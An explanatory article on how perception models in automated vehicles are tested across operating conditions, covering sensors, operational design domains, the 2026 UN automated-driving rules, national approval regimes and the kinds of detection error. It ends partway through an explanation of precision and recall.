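# Testing perception models in automated vehicles across operating conditions: what counts as evidence of safety, and what it cannot show

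## How an automated car perceives the road, and what its operating conditions are

An automated vehicle drives itself for at least part of a trip. To do that, it needs a constantly updated description of its surroundings, including where the lanes are, which shapes are people and which are posts, how far away objects are and how fast they are moving. Software builds this description from cameras, lidar (laser ranging) and radar. The central part of the software is usually a perception model, a neural network that engineers have trained on recorded and labelled driving scenes. A model that works well on a dry afternoon may work badly in fog, against a low sun or on an unlit road in the rain. Developers therefore test perception models across the conditions in which the vehicle will drive, and they offer the results to authorities and the public as evidence of safety.

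The importance of a car's perception depends on whether a person or the system is driving. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance. Auto motor und sport's *Lenk-Assistenzsysteme im Test* explains that a Level 2 car steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise throughout and be ready to take over at once. Marketing obscures this responsibility. UN rules agreed in January 2026 let some assistance systems begin a lane change or an overtaking manoeuvre on their own, and people in the trade call these systems "Level 2++". Vezess' *Érdekes döntést hozott az ENSZ, a magyar autósokat is érintheti* (2026) points out that they are still legally Level 2 and the driver is still responsible for them.

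From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software together form an automated driving system (ADS), which performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, including crash avoidance. According to Mreža's *Zašto razvoj autonomne vožnje preskače s razine 2 na razinu 4?*, the early Level 3 products did this only on certain motorway stretches or in slow traffic, at up to about 60 km/h, and the driver had to take over outside those limits. Level 4 needs no driver within its operating area, and a Level 5 system would drive anywhere. Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* dates the first Level 4 taxi service, Waymo's, to 2020 and lists no Level 5 system as of early 2026.

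For perception, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. Suppose the perception model fails to report a pedestrian in the road, an error known as a missed detection. At Level 2, a human is supposed to be watching and may still brake, but at Level 3 and above, nobody is required to watch the road while the ADS is engaged.

### One pedestrian, at dusk, in the rain

A car is travelling at 50 km/h through a city at dusk, in light rain, when a person in a dark coat steps off the kerb 40 metres ahead. The car covers 13.9 metres each second. If the wet road allows it to slow by 5 metres per second every second, it needs about 19 metres to stop, so it has to start braking within the first 21. That leaves a second and a half for everything described below.

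The camera gathers light through a lens onto an image sensor, and a processor turns the raw signal into a picture. The camera gives more detail about what objects are than any other sensor on the car. A picture does not record distance, so software has to estimate it from geometry. At dusk there is little light, so the image is noisy, and oncoming headlamps cause glare. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) adds condensation on the lens, raindrops that block part of the view, and the loss of contrast in fog. Some objects, such as a dark coat against a dark, wet street, have little contrast even without fog.

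Lidar measures the missing distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. A pulse that comes back after 267 billionths of a second has travelled 80 metres there and back, so the coat is 40 metres away. Many pulses together produce a three-dimensional cloud of points. Lidar provides its own light, so dusk does not affect it, but raindrops scatter and weaken the beam, which shortens its range and thins out the points. Mud or ice on the sensor's window blocks the beam completely. *AD²* (2026), a paper on attacks against driving systems, lists gaps between the scanning layers and weak returns from dark or mirror-like surfaces among lidar's drawbacks. The dark coat is therefore a poor target for lidar too.

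Radar transmits radio waves a few millimetres long and uses their echoes to measure how far away an object is, at what angle, and how fast it is approaching or receding. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) cites studies in which fog and rain had a negligible effect on radar and a moderate to severe one on lidar and cameras. But *AD²* goes too far in calling radar's performance independent of light and weather, because dirt and water on the radar's cover weaken the signal, as Possenti and colleagues note. Reflective surroundings can also bounce the waves so that the radar registers a "ghost", an obstacle that does not exist. Radar's geometry is also coarse, as *ObsDriveBench* (2026) observes. Metal reflects radar strongly, so a pedestrian beside a parked van returns a much weaker echo than the van does.

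The three sensors complement each other less well on this evening because the same rain degrades both the camera and the lidar. Radar still gives a usable distance and speed, but the camera, which is the best of the three at telling a person from a signpost, is performing at its worst.

The perception model takes in these measurements from each sensor separately or from all of them combined, which engineers call fusion. For each object, it reports a position, a size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The software discards any object that scores below a threshold set by the developers. A low threshold can make the car brake for shadows, while a high one can make the software discard pedestrians who appear only faintly in the sensor data. Suppose the model runs ten times a second and scores the person in the coat below the threshold in the first four frames. The car then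 first detects the person 0.4 seconds after they step off the kerb.

Tracking then links detections from successive frames into one moving object and estimates its speed and direction. A tracker that requires three consecutive detections, to avoid reacting to a momentary false one, confirms the pedestrian at 0.6 seconds. Prediction extends the path and shows that, at walking pace, the person will be in the car's lane within about a second. The object's class matters as much as its position here, because the software would predict that a post will stay where it is. Planning compares possible manoeuvres and selects braking, and the brakes build up pressure. Perception alone has taken 0.6 of the car's 1.5 seconds, with every component working as designed.

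### Lists of objects and end-to-end models

In this modular chain, perception passes a list of objects, not the raw images, to prediction and planning. Testers can therefore compare the list with ground truth, a reference description of the scene that usually comes from human annotators. If a pedestrian in the scene is missing from the list, the fault lies in perception. The drawback is that the list discards information. For example, the entry "pedestrian, 40 metres" omits the fact that the pedestrian's head is half turned, so the planner cannot use it.

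An end-to-end model is a single learned system that turns sensor data into driving outputs, typically a path for the next few seconds or steering and braking commands. It does not have to produce a list of detected objects. If it fails to brake for a pedestrian, the tester sees a bad path and has to work out whether the model missed the pedestrian, misjudged their speed, or got both right and still did not brake. Some designs also output objects or a map, which testers can score, but the driving part of the model may not have relied on that output.

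The distinction affects how people test. An open-loop test replays recorded data, which the system's outputs cannot change. This suits a modular perception model, where testers check whether the pedestrian appears on its list of objects. It suits driving less well, because if the recorded car braked, each new frame shows the view from a slowing car, even when the model under test would have kept its speed. In a closed-loop test, in simulation or with a real vehicle, the system's actions change what it senses next. If it brakes late, the pedestrian is closer and larger in the next frame, and there is less time to react.

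### The operational design domain

Developers design an ADS for a specific set of conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD), and their claims that it works cover only those conditions. ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), written mainly for Levels 3 and 4, sets out how to describe an ODD. It sorts conditions into three groups of attributes. Scenery is everything that stays in place, including road types, lanes, junctions, tunnels and the road surface. Environmental conditions include weather, particulates such as fog and dust, illumination and data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

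An earlier British specification, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), uses the same grouping and suggests numerical bands. Rain is light below 2.5 millimetres an hour, moderate up to 7.6 and heavy up to 50. Day means more than 2,000 lux and night less than 1 lux. An invented ODD for a city taxi might look like this.

| Attribute group | Inside the ODD | Outside the ODD |
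|---|---|---|
| Scenery | City streets with limits up to 50 km/h; junctions with traffic lights; pedestrian crossings; dry or wet asphalt | Motorways, tunnels, rail crossings; ice or flooding on the road |
| Environmental conditions | Day, dusk, and night under street lighting; rain up to 7.6 mm/h, averaged over one minute; optical range in mist of at least 500 m | Heavier rain, thicker fog, any snowfall; unlit streets at night |
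| Dynamic elements | Cars, lorries, cyclists, pedestrians, animals; own speed up to 50 km/h, or 30 km/h once rain exceeds 2.5 mm/h | Own speed above those limits |

The pedestrian in the dark coat is inside this ODD, but a single band can cover very different conditions. Everything between 1 and 2,000 lux counts as low ambient light, so the brightest case has two thousand times the light of the darkest, and a camera that copes at one end may fail at the other. Rain varies within seconds and over tens of metres, and it can be much heavier at the car's own position than the average, so Khastgir wants every rain limit to come with the interval and area of measurement. Fog is described by visibility, which means how far a human eye can see. Khastgir warns that this measure applies directly only to sensors that use visible light, so a radar engineer can learn very little from a visibility figure.

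Attributes also interact, as the speed limit in rain shows. A checklist with a yes or no for each attribute cannot express "50 km/h, except in rain". Khastgir recommends that developers consider combinations such as heavy rain with strong wind. For a camera, dusk with rain is an obvious combination.

An ODD also does not specify what the car has to do. Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado (2026), in *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, treat this as a gap in safety work, since "pedestrians at dusk" describes a condition but sets no standard of performance. They propose specifying competencies, each combining a behaviour, a set of conditions and a measurable criterion, for example a lane change in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap. Testers work with scenarios, which add events to the conditions, such as a person stepping off the kerb 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h. One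 ODD contains an unlimited number of scenarios.

### Designed for, met, tested

People often use "operating conditions" for three different things, none of which determines the others: the conditions a system was designed for, the conditions the car actually encounters, and the conditions in which the system has been tested. The developer states the first in the operational design domain (ODD). For the second, ISO distinguishes the target operational domain, which covers the place and circumstances of deployment, from the current operational domain, which is whatever surrounds the car at a given moment.

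The city taxi's ODD stops at 7.6 millimetres of rain an hour, but a summer storm can bring 40 in the middle of a trip. ISO accepts that in practice no ODD definition will capture everything that occurs where the system operates, and it asks for an objective boundary and for fallback manoeuvres when the car crosses it. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* that the ADS should therefore refuse to engage outside its ODD, or bring the car promptly to a safe state if conditions change on the way. To do either, the system has to recognise the conditions, and if it relies on its own sensors for that, the storm degrades its ability to do so.

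The gap between the conditions a system is designed for and those it has been tested in is harder to see from outside. Suppose the developer has tested the taxi's perception model on 10,000 pedestrians in daytime rain and 10,000 at dusk on dry streets. The test records cover rain, dusk and pedestrians, but include no pedestrians at dusk in the rain. The ODD includes that case, and a claim that the model can handle it assumes that rain and dusk do not compound each other's effects. For this reason, ISO requires developers to compare their test scenarios with the ODD. This comparison leads to measures of coverage, meaning how much of a defined set of conditions the tests have reached. ISO also considers tests outside the ODD important, because the system may be used in situations it was not designed for.

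### A model without a definition of "pedestrian"

Testing is only one way to gain confidence that ordinary software is correct. A function that computes stopping distance from speed and deceleration is specified by a formula, and a reviewer can check the code against that formula line by line. In some cases, it is also possible to prove mathematically that the code is correct for every possible input.

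No such comparison is possible for a perception model. Training adjusts the model's millions of numerical weights until its outputs match the labelled examples. No weight stands for "has two legs", and no line of code defines a pedestrian. An engineer could not write that definition in terms of pixels and laser points either, because it would have to include a wheelchair user, a child under an umbrella and a worker carrying a door, but exclude the cyclist on a poster. The training examples take the place of a specification, and they are a finite sample of an open-ended category.

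Engineers can still verify the code that runs the network, the quality of the labels and the timing of the computer. For some networks, mathematicians can also prove that small changes to a particular image will not alter the answer, but such a proof covers only that image and images very similar to it. People want to know whether the model will detect pedestrians it has yet to encounter, and engineers can only infer this from how it has behaved so far.

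To gather evidence for that inference, developers score models on labelled datasets, measure coverage, run simulations, stage encounters on test tracks, and count road miles and crashes. Monitoring functions in the car also look for signs of degraded sensing during a trip. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, combines the results. The UN regulation described by UN News (2026) calls for simulation, track testing and real-world trials, and for continuous monitoring once the vehicles are on the road.

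## What laws and approval authorities ask manufacturers to show

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on technical rules for cars, adopted two closely related sets of rules for automated driving systems. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a model text that countries such as the United States can turn into national law. Both apply to the whole driving system, so a manufacturer has to show that the car drives safely, and its perception model's performance is one part of the evidence.

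### Two legal tests of "safe enough"

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, the draft regulation requires an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

US law has long used the phrase "unreasonable risk", which is part of the statutory definition of motor vehicle safety, as the product-testing organisation Consumer Reports (2026) explains in its comments on the draft. The US authority mostly decides what is unreasonable when it pursues a defect or a breach of a standard. For perception, the phrase leaves open how many missed detections are too many, and over which conditions to average them. Suppose a model misses one pedestrian in 500 at dusk in the rain and one in 10,000 the rest of the time, and that 1 per cent of its encounters with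 pedestrians happen at dusk in the rain. Its overall rate is about one in 8,400, which looks only slightly worse than the rate in other conditions, although a pedestrian at dusk in the rain is 20 times as likely to go undetected. A manufacturer could defend the overall rate as reasonable while an authority rejects the rate at dusk in the rain, and the legal phrase does not settle which of them is right.

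Nolte and Salem (2025) warn that contradictory definitions of "safety" in rules and standards can put companies at a disadvantage in tightly regulated markets such as the European Union. Contradictory definitions also make approvals hard to compare, since two authorities can use the same words but accept different levels of risk.

The result of the comparison with a human driver depends on which driver is chosen. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, suppliers and developers of automated vehicles in the US, objects that the draft neither defines the baseline nor specifies how a manufacturer would demonstrate equivalence. With the pedestrian in the dark coat 40 metres ahead, a driver in the same car on the same wet road who reacts in one second stops after about 33 metres. A driver who takes two seconds hits the pedestrian at about 30 km/h. An ADS that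 takes 1.8 seconds to detect the pedestrian and start braking hits them at about 24 km/h, so it would pass if compared with the slower driver but fail if compared with the quicker one.

A careful driver might also have slowed down because the street was dark. The test concerns driving as a whole, so a system could meet it despite mediocre perception by driving slowly, or fail it despite excellent perception by driving too fast. Human performance is also a poor guide to errors that people rarely make. A perception model may overlook a person in plain view because of an odd outline or unusual clothing, which an attentive driver seldom does.

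The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission considered other human benchmarks when they advised on British legislation, including a driver who does not cause a fault accident and the average human driver. Some of the people they consulted thought that these two standards and the "competent and careful" one were all too low. Being safer than the average driver is probably the easiest of the three to achieve, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

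Draft guidance on the UN rules lets manufacturers choose how to define the human standard. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, on the regulation-tracking website GlobalAutoRegs, summarises a proposal under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply that standard. They may model a reference driver, describe the behaviour they expect of a good driver, or combine the two. The proposal does not presume that any approach is better than another, but according to the fuller GlobalAutoRegs entry, it calls for care in selecting and interpreting data on real drivers. The manufacturer therefore proposes the standard for assessing its own system, and the authority has to judge both the standard and the system.

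### What the UN rules require

Regulation No. 185 is not yet binding. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to governments on 30 July 2026. It would be adopted and enter into force on the same day, unless more than a fifth of the parties to the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. The "roughly one month" that UN News gave in June therefore does not apply to this regulation. The Global Technical Regulation follows a different route, described in *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US authority for vehicle safety. Each party to a separate 1998 agreement should start a national process to adopt all or part of the text, and a party that cannot do so must tell the World Forum why.

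The two texts share most of their technical content. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the World Forum in March 2026 that the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

A safety management system is the set of processes a company uses to find and control risks, from design through to use on the road. Authorities audit these processes. For perception, an auditor might ask who decides whether the training data contain enough pedestrians in rain, or who can stop a software release when the new model does worse at dusk. An audit can show that a procedure exists and that staff follow it, but not how often the model misses a pedestrian. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation similarly objects that rules about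 processes do not set a minimum level of safety performance. It adds that the draft does not specify how often audits take place or set clear qualifications for auditors.

Manufacturers must also test virtually, on tracks and on real roads (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026), and they must show that their test environments, including simulators, are credible. They then document a safety case, which the draft divides into claims, arguments and evidence. For the dusk example, the claim might be that the car avoids pedestrians who step off the kerb in light rain at speeds up to 50 km/h. The evidence might be dataset scores for wet evenings, simulated crossings and a series of track runs. The argument would be the manufacturer's reasons why these results hold for streets and people outside the tests. The draft also calls for an independent review of the safety case but, according to the Alliance for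 Automotive Innovation, does not specify whether the reviewer must come from outside the company.

The authority assesses the safety case and can run its own confirmatory tests. The draft makes these tests optional for each country and does not define the scenarios precisely. They are useful for exposing gross faults and checking whether the manufacturer's results are believable, but they are much less likely to reveal rare errors. If a model misses a pedestrian once in a thousand encounters, twenty runs with a dummy have about a 2 per cent chance of revealing the error. SAE International has proposed guidance for cases where the car hits something during the manufacturer's road tests or the authority's tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the proposal, the manufacturer would have to analyse the root cause and, if the ADS had contributed, show before approval that it had dealt with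 the factors behind the collision.

Once the cars are in use, manufacturers notify the authority promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant and critical events, and report periodically on broader trends. The thresholds for the more serious events depend partly on consequences, such as an injury that needs medical attention or a vehicle that needs towing. A missed detection that ends with the pedestrian jumping back onto the kerb involves neither. The draft guidance also lists failures to meet the driving requirements as reportable, but a manufacturer can report a missed pedestrian only if it knows about the miss.

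The European Commission has been studying indicators that could detect such near misses, in work that GlobalAutoRegs summarises. The researchers used SHRP2, a dataset with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, to measure how well simple quantities distinguish crashes from normal driving. Distance headway, the gap to the vehicle in front, reached an area under the curve of 0.883, and time-to-collision reached 0.832. The area under the curve is the probability that an indicator ranks a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 would be guesswork. These results are encouraging for monitoring a fleet, but an automated car calculates both quantities only for objects it has detected. If it misses a pedestrian, it has no time-to-collision for that pedestrian unless somebody later reconstructs the scene from the raw recordings.

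### Operating conditions and the missing number

The UN rules tie the evidence to the ODD. According to Consumer Reports, the draft requires an ADS to detect and respond to relevant objects and events, perform in nominal, critical and failure situations, and manage the boundaries of its ODD safely, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a minimal risk condition such as a controlled stop. An annex to Regulation No. 185 lists behaviours of pedestrians, cyclists and animals. At a meeting in May 2026, experts discussed a proposal from the organisation Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026), some of them asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects. Their question shows that a rule can name a category without defining its limits.

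How much of the ODD a manufacturer has to test is a matter of judgement. The safety case must address "reasonably foreseeable" situations, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation complains that the draft offers no guidance on how many scenarios are sufficient, which in its view creates an infinite test space. The complaint is fair, but the lack of guidance can also help a manufacturer that has tested too little to claim that it has tested enough. The group also argues that companies already have a strong incentive to define the ODD precisely, because a loose definition means more validation work. This is true of the ODD's outer boundary, but companies can have an incentive to divide the conditions inside it coarsely, since a single "low light" band takes fewer tests than five bands between dusk and darkness.

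Regulators' and commenters' accounts of the UN rules mention no minimum detection rate for pedestrians, or any other numerical threshold for the perception model. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes a safety-case approach without a single "bright-line" performance metric. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which reviewed the January draft section by section, objects repeatedly that it lacks quantitative criteria. The later changes that GlobalAutoRegs lists mostly concern numbering, brackets and cross-references, apart from amendments to fallback requirements and data recording, so they are unlikely to have added a detection threshold.

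An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, originally set such a number. It required systems operating at up to 60 km/h to have a declared forward detection range of at least 46 metres. This was workable for a car following its lane in slow motorway traffic, but it didn't specify how often the system had to detect objects within that range. It would also be hard to choose one distance for both a slow shuttle in a city centre and a lorry on a motorway, which is a reasonable argument for leaving the figure to each safety case. But outsiders then cannot tell from an approval how well the perception model has to work.

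### Guidance that is still in draft

Governments are preparing a guidance and interpretation document to help manufacturers and authorities apply the rules consistently. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) records that the UN working party on automated vehicles reviewed drafts in May and September 2026. A version dated 13 November 2026 went to the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November for consideration, and the working party has scheduled the official document for possible adoption in March 2027. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts cover how to define an ODD, structure a safety case and approach confirmatory tests, and when an occurrence is serious enough to report. Because the drafts interpret the requirements without adding new ones, they can make the evidence more uniform but cannot set a threshold where the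 regulation has none.

A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. In the first case, manufacturers must meet a requirement that the authority has no agreed way to check.

In a paper, Japan says that end-to-end models give limited insight into how they reach decisions, and that it is difficult to reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposes identifying the issues before considering requirements specific to these systems. Until then, a safety case for an end-to-end model may contain no separate evidence on perception.

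The Netherlands has proposed an "AI management system", a further set of company processes for data, model development, verification and model changes. One stated advantage is that authorities would not need special test procedures for AI or a new approval for each model update. That would suit manufacturers who retrain their models often. It would also make safety depend heavily on the company's own checks, because a retrained perception model can improve on average yet get worse at detecting, say, cyclists at night. GlobalAutoRegs gives January 2028 as the target for intermediate drafts of the amendments to the two UN texts, and January 2029 as the latest date for final drafts.

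### Who checks the evidence, and when

National regimes differ most in whether an authority examines the evidence before the cars carry passengers.

| Regime | Who sees the evidence | Who checks it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 | The approval authority and its technical service | The same bodies, with optional confirmatory tests | Before approval, then through in-service reports |
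| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | A national approval authority or its technical service | The same bodies | Before approval, then through data from use |
| US federal rules | Mainly the manufacturer; NHTSA receives crash reports and can demand more | The manufacturer certifies; NHTSA investigates | Mostly after deployment |
| California | The Department of Motor Vehicles, and the Public Utilities Commission for passenger services | Both agencies, through permits | Before testing and before commercial use, then through reports |
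| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The transport secretary and the agencies acting for the government | The government, with inspectors for incidents | Before authorisation and during use, once the Act applies in full |
| China | The industry ministry | The ministry, through product approval | Before the model is admitted to the road |

The 1958 agreement provides for reciprocal recognition of approvals, so a vehicle approved under Regulation No. 185 in one country can be admitted to many others. In January 2026 the Swiss delegate asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities would also apply to authorities that receive an approval from abroad. The British delegate replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A receiving country may therefore admit cars that depend on a perception model without having anyone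 able to assess such models. The approval then accounts for differences in road markings, clothing or winter light between the two countries only to the extent that the granting authority considered them.

British officials have also begun to examine whether an authority could approve an ADS as a separate unit that a supplier could sell to several carmakers. In their paper, also on GlobalAutoRegs, they say this could reduce repeated assessments, but warn that suppliers might withhold information and that legal responsibility could become unclear. They would still validate the ADS in the actual vehicle. Perception is a good reason to do so, because a camera behind a different windscreen or a lidar mounted half a metre lower gives the model different data.

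In the European Union, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), in force in a version consolidated on 24 March 2026, sets binding rules for fully automated vehicles. According to its preamble, it combines performance requirements and tests with documentation in which the manufacturer demonstrates that the system poses no unreasonable risk in the relevant scenarios and over its lifetime. The system must handle cyclists, pedestrians, objects on the road, roadworks and environmental conditions, among other things, according to a summary from the French transport ministry, DGITM (2022). It must also avoid every collision it can safely avoid. A 2026 amendment adds separate specifications for automated valet parking. Under the amended text, approval authorities or their technical services carry out the assessment.

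A footnote in the EU text of 2022 suggests an indicative overall acceptance criterion of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in ten million hours, for vehicles comparable with existing transport. To derive a detection rate from it, a manufacturer would have to estimate how often the car meets pedestrians, how often a missed detection leads to a collision and how often such a collision is fatal. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) criticised the draft and wanted regulators to set acceptable safety levels and manufacturers to demonstrate that they meet them. It also found the provisions weak on verifying that the system recognises when it is reaching the edge of its ODD, which is partly a task for perception.

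The United States does not require approval before vehicles are sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and NHTSA intervenes through enforcement and defect investigations. Those standards do not set a level of driving competence for an ADS. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes NHTSA as acknowledging that the data, methods and metrics for such standards do not yet exist. NHTSA receives reports of certain crashes under a 2021 standing order. Crashes can lead to an investigation of how a system perceives the road, as with Tesla's driver assistance in reduced visibility. In July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new voluntary guidance, with safety cases and validation among the possible topics. Comments are due by 31 July 2027, and the deadline may move, so federal practice will probably keep relying on certification and investigation for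 some time.

California adds a check before deployment. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial deployment, and its Public Utilities Commission authorises passenger services. In October 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian. One ground was that the company had misrepresented safety information. A regulator that can refuse permits still depends heavily on the information manufacturers choose to give it.

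In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 addresses that dependence by making it a criminal offence to give false safety information or withhold relevant information. The Act requires safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. It also provides for vehicles to be authorised before use and creates inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame. The government plans to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, so it is not yet clear how demanding the scheme will be about perception.

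China's industry ministry approves vehicle models individually. In December 2025 it approved its first two Level 3 cars, one from Changan and one from Arcfox, for use on designated roads. In January 2026 the Chinese delegate told the UN working party that China's corresponding regulation builds on the draft global text and adds more detailed provisions.

### What industry and consumer groups want changed

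NHTSA invited comments on the draft global regulation in early 2026. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation and Consumer Reports both submitted comments on 23 February, and both want objective criteria for the comparison with a human driver. AAMVA (2026), which represents the state officials who license drivers and register vehicles, likewise supports performance requirements over prescriptive ones.

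The industry group would use "unreasonable risk" as the standard until someone develops a measurable human benchmark. This is more workable for manufacturers because it allows for collisions that no driver could prevent. But "unreasonable risk" is also undefined, like the standard it would replace, and Consumer Reports points out that the US authority usually decides what is unreasonable through its defect and noncompliance powers. So a pedestrian may already have been hit before anyone outside the company examines the perception model.

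The same dispute also covers sensor limits. Under the draft, the driving behaviour of the ADS "shall not cause collisions". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation considers this unachievable and names obscured sensors among the inherent limitations of any driving system. That objection is fair for a sudden splash of mud, but weaker for rain or fog that builds up over several minutes, because under the rules the car should also recognise the limits of its ODD and respond to them. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* describes a related proposal for the guidance document, which would no longer treat every collision as an example of a failure to meet the requirements, since some are unavoidable or the fault of others. This is sensible as long as somebody independent can examine which collisions were unavoidable.

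The two organisations differ most over independent checking. Consumer Reports fears that safety cases will become "unreviewed self-attestations" and asks for assessment by the agency, outside experts or some equivalent means. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supports safety cases in principle but opposes official review before deployment. It argues that US law gives NHTSA no authority for this, that review would delay technology that improves safety, and that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft envisages. It would accept documentation reviews and audits, and reviewers employed by the manufacturer if they are organisationally separate from the developers. The argument about capacity is serious, because an authority without perception specialists could approve a weak case simply because it is long. It also supports training such specialists,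 and it casts some doubt on the approvals that some countries already require.

They also disagree about disclosure. The industry group wants confidentiality agreements for everyone who sees the evidence, redacted public versions where appropriate, and protection against the use of internal safety analyses as admissions in court. It also wants reporting thresholds like those in the existing US crash-reporting order. Consumer Reports wants the reports to include whether the car was outside its ODD, whether a relevant system had failed, and how many miles the fleet had driven with the ADS engaged. Without the mileage, analysts can't calculate crash rates. To judge perception at dusk in the rain, an analyst would also need the miles driven in those conditions, which a fleet total does not provide.

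Most US adults appear to support a more direct test. In a nationally representative Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 US adults in December 2024, 59 per cent strongly supported and another 20 per cent somewhat supported a "vision test" for automated vehicles, which would check that they detect and respond to vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver does. The survey did not settle the test's design. Its designers would still have to choose the weather, the light, the pedestrians and the pass mark, which the UN rules leave largely to each manufacturer's safety case.

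## When a perception error becomes a safety failure

Perception models often make errors, but most of these errors do not change how the car drives. If a taxi's model misses a bicycle chained to a railing, the taxi drives past just as it would have if the model had detected it. A detection rate in a safety case is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which errors it includes and what the car would have done without them.

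### Six kinds of error

| Error | What happens | Harmless example | Dangerous example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | The model does not report an object that is there | A parked car behind a barrier | A person stepping into the lane |
| False detection | The model reports an object that is not there | A phantom car 30 metres behind | A phantom car ahead on a motorway, with a lorry following closely |
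| Misclassification | The model reports the object as the wrong class | A van reported as a lorry | A pedestrian reported as a post, which the software expects to stay still |
| Position error | The reported place, size or heading is wrong | A car 80 metres away placed half a metre too near | A cyclist at the edge of the lane placed half a metre outside it |
| Late detection | The model reports the object only some time after it came into view | A person waiting at a bus stop | A person crossing 25 metres ahead |
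| Lost track | The software stops linking detections of the same object and loses its speed and history | A parked car | The car in front, just as it brakes |

Losing track of a vehicle for only a few frames can cause a crash. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes simulated highway driving in which the vehicle in front disappeared from the perception output for more than 0.4 seconds. When it reappeared, the controller treated it as a new object. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of the runs ended in a collision. In stop-and-go traffic, false negatives led to fewer collisions, but the distance to the vehicle in front fell below one metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent of normal runs. These runs simulated deliberate attacks on the lidar, so they do not show how often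 such tracking losses occur in ordinary traffic.

### A pedestrian first detected at 28 metres

The distance a car needs to stop is the distance it covers before the brakes act, plus the braking distance:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / (2a)

Here v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the car travels 6.9 metres during a half-second delay. If it can brake at 6 m/s², it needs another 16.1 metres and stops in about 23 metres. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs another 24.1 metres and stops in about 31 metres.

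Suppose the perception model first detects a pedestrian standing in the lane when the car is 28 metres away. The car stops five metres short on a dry road but hits the pedestrian at about 18 km/h on a wet one, even though the perception model's output is the same. If the planner had slowed the car to 40 km/h because of the rain, the car would have stopped within 21 metres on the wet road and not hit the pedestrian.

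The five metres to spare on the better road correspond to 0.36 seconds of travel. If the model runs ten times a second, it could miss the pedestrian for three more frames without a collision, but a fourth would lead to one at just under 10 km/h. A useful perception requirement therefore specifies the distance by which the model must have reported the pedestrian, which depends on speed, grip and the delay in the rest of the system.

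Researchers need a similar calculation to decide which collisions better perception could have prevented. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) excludes side and rear impacts, and also collisions where the need to brake arose less than v/(6 m/s²) + 0.4 seconds before contact. At 50 km/h this limit is 2.7 seconds. A car that never brakes travels 38 metres in that time, but it could have stopped for a stationary obstacle within 22 metres by braking at 6 m/s² after a 0.4-second delay. The rule therefore excludes some collisions that earlier detection would have prevented, which makes a detector look safer than it is.

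### What the standard scores count

Testers score a detector by comparing the boxes it draws around objects with the boxes in the ground truth. Precision is the share of reported objects that are real, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector reports. If a recording contains 100 pedestrians and the detector reports 95, of which 90 are real, its precision is 90/95, or about 0.95, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90.

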